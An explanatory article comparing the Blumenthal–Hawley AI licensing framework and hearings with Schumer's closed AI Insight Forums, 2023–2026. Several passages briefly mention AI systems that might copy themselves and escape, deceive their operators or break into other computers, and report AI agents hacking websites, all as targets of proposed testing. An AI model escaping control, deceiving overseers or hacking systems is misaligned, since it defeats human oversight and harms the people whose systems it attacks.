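# Richard Blumenthal's AI framework and Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums: two Senate approaches compared

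## The Judiciary subcommittee's hearings and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In 2023 the United States Senate had two prominent efforts on artificial intelligence (AI). Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, used public hearings to develop an outline for a law with rules that a regulator or a court could enforce. Its central proposal would require companies to get a government license for certain AI systems. Chuck Schumer, a Democrat from New York, led a bipartisan group of four senators that held nine closed meetings with invited experts, called the AI Insight Forums, and published a roadmap of recommendations in May 2024.

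The Senate does most of its detailed work in committees. A committee or one of its subcommittees calls witnesses, questions them in public and publishes the transcript. A hearing doesn't change the law, but it gives senators material for a bill and a record they can use to defend it. The Senate refers a new bill to the committee that handles its subject, which may amend it and vote to send it on. The majority leader then largely decides which bills reach the floor, so a bill the committee approves can still wait indefinitely. Most legislation also needs 60 of the 100 votes, as Solender notes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), and neither party had 60 seats in 2023.

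Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The two could call witnesses and draft legislation without anyone else's approval, but to pass a law they needed approval from a full committee, floor time from Majority Leader Schumer, and votes from both parties.

### How the hearings fed the framework

The subcommittee held its first AI hearing on May 16, 2023. Blumenthal opened by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his Senate speeches, and OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had written the words. Three witnesses then testified: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI.

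Altman raised licensing in his opening statement (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, hearing transcript, 2024). He gave details when John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three concrete rules. Altman wanted a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke the license. He also wanted models to pass specific safety tests before release, such as one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and he wanted independent experts to audit the results. Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and for an agency that could recall a product afterwards. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, made a comparison with nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license from a specialist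 commission.

Much of this reappeared in the outline that Blumenthal and Hawley announced on September 8, 2023, formally the "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act". The framework makes licenses conditional on testing before release and lets the licensing body audit applicants. Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, had told Altman in May that she could not picture a licensing scheme for so broad a tool, and that a rule on labeling AI images would not need one. Altman replied that he wanted licenses for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do at the time. The framework went further than Altman had, naming GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling, as an example of what a license should cover.

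Montgomery opposed a new agency. IBM favored what she called precision regulation, in which existing regulators would enforce strict rules for risky uses of AI but would not regulate the technology itself. She acknowledged that some AI tools might need a license. The framework made risky uses, her main concern, one of two grounds for licensing, but it proposed a new body despite her objection.

Blumenthal proposed some of the framework's content before any witness testified. His opening statement on May 16 called for companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access and answer for the harm they cause. Licensing was therefore the first hearing's clearest contribution to the framework. On July 25 the subcommittee heard Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The third hearing,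 on September 12, considered the framework itself. Its transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), ends with Blumenthal's remark that he could tie the framework's proposals to specific comments by Altman and other witnesses.

### The five parts of the framework

The framework is a five-paragraph outline without the definitions, penalties or deadlines of a bill. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

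The framework's first paragraph proposes a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Companies would have to register with the body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body would also monitor AI's economic effects, including those on employment. Its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, meant to keep the industry from controlling its regulator. Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside the new body. Both senators had once held that office. The text has no provision for withdrawing a license, the power that Graham and Altman had agreed on in May.

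Under the framework's liability provisions, the oversight body could act against a company whose systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harms that courts recognize. Harmed people could also sue the company themselves (a private right of action). Congress would clarify that AI gets no protection from Section 230, the US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Marcus had given the reasoning in May, when he distinguished reproducing content from generating it, and Altman had told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection. The framework also asks Congress to directly prohibit sexually explicit deepfakes of real people without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

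On national security, the framework calls for export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected on September 12 that no country controls a chokepoint in AI. He argued that buyers who cannot get American chips will buy others, and that programmers will then write software for those. Nvidia had sales at stake, though his argument does not depend on that. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, answered that a company or a country still has to be clear about how it wants others to use its technology, even if that costs it business.

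The transparency paragraph would require developers to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limits, accuracy and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate the model. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes or mark them by other technical means, and the oversight body would run a public database that includes serious incidents. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the subcommittee that transparency was necessary but only a "half measure", because knowing how a harmful system works does not stop the harm. The framework partly meets this objection by pairing disclosure with liability.

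The framework's last paragraph covers consumers and children. Companies that use AI for consequential decisions would have to tell the people affected and offer human review. Consumers would control how AI systems use their personal data, and the framework would strictly limit generative AI involving children. Hawley's questions to Smith show the difference between such a rule and a promise. He asked Smith to commit Microsoft to raising the minimum age for its Bing chatbot, which both men took to be 13. Smith declined, and pointed to a chatbot's value as an algebra tutor. When Hawley asked why parents should trust the company, Smith replied that this was the purpose of a licensing obligation, and Hawley answered that no such obligation existed.

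### Who would need a license, and for what

Smith supported the framework and called licensing "indispensable" in certain high-risk scenarios, though not enough for every problem. He did not want a single agency to take over everything. In his view, the FDA, for example, should keep approving drugs and would need to learn how to assess AI. Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked harder questions, starting with the problem that a statute has to define what it regulates.

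Ossoff asked whether a law should cover the most powerful models at any given time or every model above a fixed threshold. Smith said that people in industry, government and universities were still working on the answer. A model like GPT-4 is expensive to create, so only a handful exist and a regulator can keep track of them. But Smith also imagined an academic releasing a small open-source model that does four things well instead of ten thousand, and that somebody could use to create the next dangerous virus. A threshold based on size or cost would miss that model unless it were set low enough to include a great many harmless ones. Smith acknowledged this tension, saying that a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies can have one, and that developers who do not need one should not have to apply.

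The discussion then turned to which activity the license would permit. Ossoff listed training a model to a certain level, selling access to it, and buying or deploying it. Smith answered that it should mostly be a license to deploy. For training, he suggested a lighter duty, under which a developer might have to tell an independent authority when a training run begins and ends. Ossoff asked whether Microsoft would need a license to build a GPT model into its Office software, or whether the model would need one before OpenAI could offer it to Microsoft. Smith chose the latter and compared it to aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration certifies a Boeing airplane as safe before United Airlines can fly it.

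Dally would have judged a model's risk by the consequences of its use. A model that determines a medical procedure carries high risk, while one that controls a building's temperature may at worst waste some power. He warned against huge barriers for academics and entrepreneurs with a good idea, and linked avoiding such barriers to keeping the United States ahead in AI. He also doubted that rules on training could work at all, because the parameters of even very large models fit on a USB drive and developers who cannot train a model in the United States will train it somewhere else.

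Both company witnesses put the checkpoint after training, but Smith would certify the model and Dally would regulate the application. The framework has room for both, since it covers general-purpose models and high-risk uses. Neither the framework nor Blumenthal's summary that day, a licensing regime for companies "engaged in high-risk AI development", specifies whether a company needs a license before it starts training or only before release. A license to train would let the government stop a dangerous system before it exists, but inspectors would need to know who is training what. Hartzog warned that trying to follow the entire chain of AI development would take surveillance on a scale never seen before.

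He also had a more basic reservation, that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a particular system should exist. He wanted bans on emotion recognition, biometric surveillance in public spaces, predictive policing and social scoring, and he considered facial recognition, which the framework would license, too dangerous to permit.

Kennedy said that most senators knew little more about AI than that it might make life better if it did not make life worse first. He said Congress was not nearly ready to write a comprehensive bill and would more likely take "baby steps". He offered as an example a short bill with Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, that would give consumers the right to know when AI has generated content and who owns the system.

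### From the framework to the bill of 2025

Blumenthal told the same hearing that he hoped to have legislation by the end of the year, but the year ended without it. AGORA's September 2024 copy of the framework still lists it as proposed but not enacted.

The two senators returned to the idea on September 29, 2025, by which time Republicans held the majority. Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), with Blumenthal as his cosponsor. The bill is much narrower and more exact than the framework. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program that tests advanced AI systems for signs that they might escape human control, deceive their operators, help an adversary build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers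 a model learns in training). Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these duties, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

The bill answers both of Ossoff's questions. It covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), which is a fixed threshold of computing power. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. The threshold would exclude Smith's example of a small model with one dangerous skill. As for the regulated act, the duty to take part applies to anyone who takes steps to start a training run of this size, while the prohibition applies to deployment. That is close to what Smith proposed in 2023. The bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a company could use an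 untested system internally without violating the prohibition, though the duty to take part would still apply.

This is a condition on release, but a weaker one than a license, because the bill sets no pass mark and does not let the department refuse release because of test results. Developers receive a formal report on the risks that the tests identify, but a company that cooperates fully could still deploy a system that tested badly. The bill addresses licensing only by requiring the Secretary to send Congress, within 360 days of enactment, a plan for permanent oversight with recommendations on certification and licensing. The Secretary would also have to develop options, including possible nationalization, for preventing or managing AI that surpasses humans in most domains. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

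Most of the framework's other parts are absent from the bill, as a comparison of the two texts makes plain.

| | Framework of 2023 | Bill of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | Those with systems that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train |
| What they need | A license, with risk management, testing, data governance and incident reports | Participation in federal testing and disclosure to the government on request |
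| Overseer | New independent body | Department of Energy |
| Private lawsuits and Section 230 | Harmed people can sue; no Section 230 shield for AI | No provision |
| Information for the public | Disclosures, watermarks and an incident database | No provision; the testing is classified |
| Exports to adversaries | Export controls and sanctions | No provision |
| Consumers and children | Notice, human review, data control and limits for children | No provision |

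The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and in June 2026 the bill tracker Legisletter still listed that referral as the latest action on its page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. In September 2026 the sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote. In a letter that Solender reported, they cited recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites and systems, and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. The week before, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned about existential risks from their companies' products. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, signaled that his chamber would not act before a recess that ran past the November election, and President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found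 no consensus in Congress.

The bill also had a rival with more powerful sponsors. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, described a draft by Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, and two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune, which Gold's sources called the only viable option before 2027. Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, where the Hawley–Blumenthal bill was waiting, and Thune was by then majority leader and controlled the floor, as Schumer had in 2023. Four days later, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill lacks. Their draft would also override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by September 29 the talks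 had stalled and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the election.

Hawley meanwhile took up liability again, this time with Chris Murphy, Blumenthal's fellow Democrat from Connecticut. The journalist Edward Graham reported on October 1, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026), that the two had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents that would make the agents' developers and operators criminally and civilly liable.

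## Schumer's SAFE Innovation plan and the nine AI Insight Forums

While Blumenthal and Hawley were still hearing witnesses, Schumer proposed a broader plan. He presented it on June 21, 2023, five weeks after the subcommittee's first hearing, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. He called it SAFE Innovation in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability, and he put innovation ahead of all four.

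### The five aims

Schumer called innovation the plan's "north star". He said the United States had always led in the technologies that shape the modern world, and that AI could be its most spectacular innovation yet. He left the government's role open, asking how to balance collaboration with competition among developers, and private AI systems with open ones. He also asked how much federal tax and spending support AI needed, if any, and how to keep a few big companies from shutting everyone else out.

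Schumer used "security" to mean the security of both the country and its workers. He wanted guardrails to stop foreign adversaries and criminal groups from misusing American advances, and measures to prevent job losses, which he expected to hit low-income workers hardest. He cited globalization as a warning, saying it had probably increased overall wealth but eliminated tens of millions of jobs, and that Congress had been far too slow to help. Accountability concerned companies that might use AI to track children, exploit people with addictions or bring racial bias into hiring. It also meant credit and payment for writers, artists and inventors whose work others use. The foundations were liberty, civil rights and above all elections, which fabricated footage of candidates could disrupt as early as 2024.

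Schumer thought explainability might be the hardest of the plan's five parts. He wanted to require companies to let users find out, in simple terms, why a system gave a particular answer and where the answer came from. But he opposed forcing companies to reveal their algorithms, which he said would stifle innovation and help adversaries. He also acknowledged that even experts do not always know why a model produces its answers, so companies could not meet such a requirement without further research. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework called for more ordinary disclosures.

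Schumer defended safety measures partly as a way to protect innovation. He argued that if people think developers are working unsafely, AI's progress could slow or even halt. In the discussion after the speech, he again warned that the public could pull back because AI seems too dangerous (CSIS, 2023). Because this argument depends on public confidence, it gives little guidance on a rule that would prevent harm but slow down a product people already trust. His other argument, which was closer to Blumenthal's, was that companies may not adopt safeguards on their own, and certainly not if their competitors do not have to. This supports binding rules, because one company's voluntary promise does not restrain another.

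The plan had no statutory text and did not propose a regulator, a license or a penalty. Schumer told the CSIS audience that he and his staff had spoken to more than 100 groups and were confident they had the right questions, though not all the answers. He set no deadline but expected legislation to take months, not years.

### Why Schumer wanted forums as well as hearings

At a typical hearing, witnesses read opening statements and each senator then has five minutes for questions, often on a different subject from the previous senator's. Schumer argued that Congress could not develop the right policies this way, because AI would have changed by the time Congress acted. Congress also had little earlier AI legislation to build on. He wanted developers, skeptics, workers and security experts to debate at one table and do "years of work in a matter of months".

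This argument leaves out that senators at a hearing can press a witness with follow-up questions, as Ossoff did when he got Microsoft's Brad Smith to specify what a license would permit. Forum guests talking among themselves might never have been so specific, but those who disagreed could answer one another at length.

Schumer intended committees to remain the "key drivers" of AI policy even with the forums in place, holding hearings on legislation and building support in both parties. The week before the speech, he had asked committee chairs to look for areas where they could work with Republicans. He named Blumenthal and Hawley among the senators whose help he wanted, but neither joined the group he chose to lead the effort. That group, which became known as the AI Working Group, consisted of Schumer, Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South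 Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

### How a forum worked

Axios (2023) reported that Schumer said he had called each of the 22 guests for the first forum himself. According to the working group's later roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the senators wanted every forum to include a mix of companies that build or use AI, suppliers of its hardware and software, and people from universities, think tanks, labor unions and civil rights groups. The senators put the total at more than 150 experts, while Fortune (2023) reported 165 guests.

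The first forum was closed to the press and the public, though the organizers promised a summary afterwards, according to VentureBeat. Schumer told reporters that later forums could be open, but in December Axios (2023) still described the sessions as closed-door. VentureBeat reported that Schumer had said in July that the guests would talk while senators and their staffs "just listen". Senators from outside the working group could attend, but at the first forum senators could not question the executives directly, according to Axios (2023). Some senators objected to both the closed doors and the limit on questions. The four organizers had a larger role, and each was to lead part of the discussion at the eighth forum.

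Guests also submitted written statements of up to five pages beforehand, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023). Schumer's office published statements from each forum's guests on pages such as *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. These statements are the best public evidence of what the guests wanted, but they don't show how guests answered one another or whether anyone changed their mind.

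The forums' subjects ranged from broad questions about regulation to national security. The dates for three of the middle sessions come from participants' documents: *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023) for innovation; Surman's *Written Submission* (2023) for privacy and liability; and the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI* (2023) for transparency and copyright.

| Date in 2023 | Subject |
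|---|---|
| September 13 | Opening forum on AI's benefits, risks and regulation |
| October 24 | Innovation |
| Between October 24 and December 6 | The workforce |
| Between October 24 and December 6 | High-impact uses of AI |
| Between October 24 and December 6 | Elections and democracy |
| November 8 | Privacy and liability |
| November 29 | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright |
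| December 6 | Long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios" |
| December 6 | National security |

### The first forum

More than 60 senators came to the opening forum on September 13, the day after Blumenthal's subcommittee discussed its framework in public. The panel included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of Tesla and X, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, The Hill reported. It also included civil rights advocates and labor leaders, such as Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers.

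In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer used "innovation" in two senses. Transformative innovation would produce benefits such as new cures and better education. Sustainable innovation meant safeguards, including legislation to make AI systems more accountable and secure. He wanted both, so he could put innovation first and still support regulation.

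In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*, Schumer said he asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. He also said that one participant had asked for $32 billion for transformational innovation, and added that the need for government guardrails was perhaps even greater.

The show of hands settled little because the question was so broad. Even someone who opposed a new agency, as IBM had in May, could have raised a hand. Musk wanted a federal department of AI, according to Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023). In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) agreed only that Congress should "engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards". Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says*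 (2023) found no agreement on what steps to take, and The Hill found none on which agency should be responsible.

### The eighth forum: who wanted binding rules

The forum on long-term risk shows these disagreements in more detail. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside an hour for risks and an hour for solutions, and asked what guardrails, "if any", Congress should put in place. His office's page, *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, has statements from 15 guests, including AI developers, investors, academics and policy researchers.

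Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, proposed a new federal office with the power to license the development of the most advanced AI. Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI safe once it is smarter than people. He expected that developers who built such a system with current knowledge would lose control of it, and that the most likely outcome was human extinction. Until the licensing office existed, his plan would require companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which could stop development in a national security emergency. Bourgon noted that President Biden's recent executive order required companies to report test results but did not clearly require them to run tests, so a company could avoid reporting bad results by not testing.

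In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) argued that developers of potentially catastrophic systems should have to demonstrate that the systems are safe before fully training or deploying them. This would impose the same kind of control as a license, though he did not use that word. The company would bear the burden of proof, as a drug maker does when seeking approval for a medicine. Government could halt development, and a regulator would hold a one-way off-switch. His proposal was more specific than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which leaves open when a developer would need a license.

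Stuart Russell would also put the burden on developers, but at the point of release. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he wanted proof that a system would not cross certain "red lines", such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or revealing classified information. If a system crossed one, its provider would have to withdraw it from the market and might be fined. Russell and Bengio had both testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in July, so senators heard some of the same people argue for government approval in both processes.

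Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, wanted binding rules for different reasons. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she said it was a mistake to focus on hypothetical catastrophes while AI was already contributing to false arrests and biased medical treatment. She asked Congress to require testing, evaluation and reporting, which she argued would address present harms and help regulators find new dangers as they emerged.

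### The case against licensing

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed licensing because he expected large companies to exploit it against startups. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he also warned that excessive regulation would give China the lead. His firm invests in startups, so it had an interest in the outcome, but Smith had raised a similar concern about licenses that only a few big companies could get.

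Casado's defense of open-source AI is weaker. He argued that publishing software lets many people find and fix its flaws, and that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem of explaining a model's conclusions. Russell and Bourgon both wrote that nobody understood how large models work internally. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, which was studying the question, called it "a very difficult problem". Outsiders can still test an open model, but they cannot check its billions of numbers for faults the way they would check ordinary code. Bengio also objected that once a developer releases a powerful model for download, no one can keep track of the copies. He wanted a regulator to decide whether to allow such releases.

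Andrew Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund, would regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* compares models to electric motors. A small motor can go into a dangerous medical device and a large one into a safe car, so a motor's power is a poor measure of risk. For the same reason, Ng rejected rules based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Bengio acknowledged that computation was only a proxy, but regulators need some way to decide which systems to examine before anyone knows what those systems can do. Ng's approach suits harms that arise from a particular use, but it would come too late for the danger that worried Bengio most, a system that escapes control before it becomes a product.

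Ng also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 100 years. He put the probability at under 1 in 1,000 that a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, under 1 in 100 that other systems fail to stop it, and under 1 in 100 that it gains the means. Multiplying these gives a chance of under 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. If each probability were ten times higher, the result would be 1 in 10,000, so the estimate cannot resolve disagreement about the probabilities.

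He supported some binding rules, namely safety requirements for risky applications and mandatory transparency for companies with many users. He also quoted Blumenthal's warning that Congress had failed to act in time on social media.

### Voluntary measures and Schumer's summary

The two leading AI companies at the forum mostly described their own safety policies. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) presented Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. He hoped it could serve as a prototype for regulation but did not ask for licensing. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, Mądry (2023) described how OpenAI planned to test for catastrophic risks and requested no legislation, although Altman had asked senators for licensing in May.

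Other guests thought the government should first learn more. Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, proposed an institute to detect the arrival of AI with general human-level abilities. Companies could take part voluntarily. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus*, Titus (2023), a scientist at the University of Southern California, addressed the fear that AI would help people make biological weapons. He wanted researchers to measure how much a model adds to what anyone can already find online. He warned that without that comparison, lawmakers might restrict useful medical research for little gain in safety.

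In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer thought everyone could agree on the need to "create and enforce guardrails" against a race to the bottom. He did not mention licensing or propose who would enforce them. Ng could accept enforceable rules for medical devices, and Bourgon for training a model, but they disagreed on whether the government should be able to stop that training. Attendees described a clear divide over the extent of the risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Schumer wanted the committees to begin writing and introducing legislation in early 2024.

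## What Blumenthal and other senators said about the closed forums

In the week of September 11, 2023, the subcommittee held its public hearing on the framework on Tuesday, and Schumer held his first closed forum on Wednesday. Brad Smith of Microsoft was expected at both. Politico's *What Microsoft’s Brad Smith wants from Schumer on AI* listed him among the tech leaders joining the forum, but the participants named in Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (2023) include Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and not Smith.

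Seven senators attended the hearing, and more than 60 attended the forum. That week, several of them and some who stayed away argued in the press about whether the forum should have been held in that form.

### Objections to the format and the guests

Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, belonged to Schumer's leadership team. In the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023), she said tech billionaires who want to lobby Congress over the rules should do so in public. She said Congress already had hearings for that, where senators can ask executives tough questions, sometimes under oath. She attended the forum anyway, and told Raw Story afterwards that her voters had not sent her to Washington to sit without asking questions. She also complained that senators had no chance to react to one another. At a hearing, a senator's questions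 show colleagues what that senator cares about, which helps when they later look for a compromise.

Hawley boycotted the forum. He had told Kang (2023, *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws*) that he worried about the influence tech executives had in Schumer's private conversations. He dismissed their input as "self-serving advice" and said the labor leaders and academics were invited to improve the optics. He wanted the executives to speak under oath, where a knowing lie is perjury, or at least in public. He also argued that executives support regulation in principle but resist specific proposals. Smith was a partial exception, since he had endorsed licensing on Tuesday but had declined Hawley's request to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's chatbot.

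By only listening at the closed forum, senators gave up the chance to question witnesses as they did at Tuesday's hearing. Hawley asked Smith whether a Microsoft engineer in China could see what an American child had typed into the chatbot. Smith said he did not believe so but agreed to check and answer for the record. Hawley then asked whether the Chinese government had trained facial recognition software on a database of 10 million faces that Microsoft had released in 2016. Smith said he was not familiar with that and offered to send information. Neither exchange settled the facts, but Smith made public commitments that senators and reporters could follow up.

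Two other Republicans, neither of whom attended, objected mainly to the guests. Lindsey Graham compared the forum to legislators meeting beer distributors to solve problems with alcohol, according to Communications Daily's *Schumer's AI Forum Divides Republicans*. He did not want advice on AI from social media companies until Congress had them under control. Marco Rubio of Florida said he was not surprised that people who run big companies favor regulation, because only big companies can afford to deal with regulators.

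Opening the forums to the public would not have resolved Rubio's objection, which applies equally to Blumenthal's hearings, where OpenAI, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all testified. It is also an argument against licensing itself. Rubio also doubted licensing because he thought the US government could not control companies using AI in China or India. Graham did not share these doubts and had already introduced a bill with Warren to create a new tech regulator that would issue licenses.

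Some evidence supported the charge of self-interest. Confino (2023) found in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, promoted open-source AI two months after Meta had released its Llama 2 model for free. Executives have the same interests when they testify in public, but a hearing lets senators challenge them and outsiders check what they said.

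### The case for the forum

Todd Young and Mike Rounds, the two Republicans in the AI Working Group, defended the guest list. Young asked which experts Warren and Hawley thought were missing, and called their criticism "unhelpful". Rounds said the guests competed with one another and held different views. Figures in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) support Rounds's claim better for the first six forums together than for the first alone. About 60 percent of the guests at the first forum were public figures from high-profile tech companies. Over the first six, 44 of 108 guests came from industry and nearly 40 from civil society.

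Two senators who were often harsh on large companies or Big Tech also supported the forum. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, saw nothing wrong with bringing people together to exchange ideas, and described the forum as dialogue and listening. Ted Cruz called Warren's objection "an odd idea" and thought senators should hear from everybody involved before making up their own minds. Warren was willing to hear from executives but wanted to question them in public, so both men were answering a claim she had not quite made. At the first forum, senators could listen but did not have the dialogue Sanders described.

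A better defense of closing the forums was that people would speak more candidly. Schumer said guests could speak "unvarnished", and Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, said the organizers wanted people to feel comfortable. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, generally preferred open meetings but thought a closed one was more informal. He called it "not a bad step, at this moment" and hoped it would lead to more open ones. Schumer also cited the need for technical expertise and compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. That comparison has a weakness, since the CHIPS Act gave chipmakers money, and an industry's private advice is less reliable when Congress is considering limits on that industry.

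The first forum gave little indication of whether closed doors made participants more candid. John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, left after more than two hours of three-minute opening speeches, which he described as cordial. John Kennedy said not much can be learned from three-minute presentations. Later sessions were less formal. At the fourth forum, the chief executive of the facial recognition company Clearview AI described good uses of its technology, and a labor leader replied that others had used such tools to watch workers and identify protesters.

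At the eighth forum, Schumer asked every guest to estimate the probability of doom from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Stuart Russell said afterwards that several people had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. If he was right, senators should have considered that interest when weighing those answers. But Russell was a participant with strong views, and without a transcript the public can't check his account by comparing the answers with the guests' employers.

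The forum reached senators whom a subcommittee hearing would have missed. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, had skipped all three of Schumer's AI briefings for senators that summer. She found the forum "surprisingly helpful" and heard ideas that were new to her, such as audits of AI systems and how algorithms can reinforce discrimination. But the forums soon reached fewer senators. Miller lists 11 senators besides the hosts who attended some part of the two forums on November 8, and only two at the eighth forum in December.

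### What Blumenthal said

Blumenthal opened Tuesday's hearing by thanking Schumer, who he said had been "very supportive and interested in what we're doing here". Hawley brought up the forum. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he thanked Smith for answering questions in public and in front of the press, and said "that's the way that this ought to be done". He said only "that is what it is" about the executives who would gather the next day.

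Later in the hearing, Blumenthal returned to the subject and said he welcomed the forum because anything that helped educate senators was good. He hoped some of its guests would also appear before the subcommittee, which would invite "more than a few of them". He especially thanked Smith, because Smith also had to talk to senators privately the next day. He described the subcommittee's effort as complementary, and "not contradictory to what Senator Schumer is doing".

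Blumenthal took the same position with the Washington Examiner. He agreed with Warren about the value of hearings and pointed out that the leaders of Microsoft and OpenAI had testified at his. But he rejected the idea that senators should limit their contact with tech executives, and noted that he had met Smith before Tuesday's hearing. He said he would try to learn from "whatever source is willing to be cooperative". His meeting with Smith was also private, but Smith then testified publicly, as Blumenthal wanted the forum's guests to do.

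Blumenthal was more pointed on the day of the forum. He told Communications Daily that the forum "is not designed to produce legislation" and that "Our subcommittee will produce legislation." He now hoped that every executive who had attended would testify under oath. These remarks were the closest he came to Warren and Hawley's criticism, but he did not object to the closed doors. In his account, the forum would inform senators and his subcommittee would write the law.

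That division suited Blumenthal, but the forums' organizers had not fully agreed to it. Schumer expected committees to do the legislative work, but Roll Call reported that the other three members of the working group were helping him draw up proposals. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington who chaired the Commerce Committee, was planning a bill on deepfakes. The four organizers also introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, around the time they announced the second forum. It would create a program to reward people who find flaws in AI systems and require reports on subjects such as AI in finance and the military. The bill was far more modest than a licensing regime, but it meant that senators were also drafting AI legislation outside Blumenthal's subcommittee.

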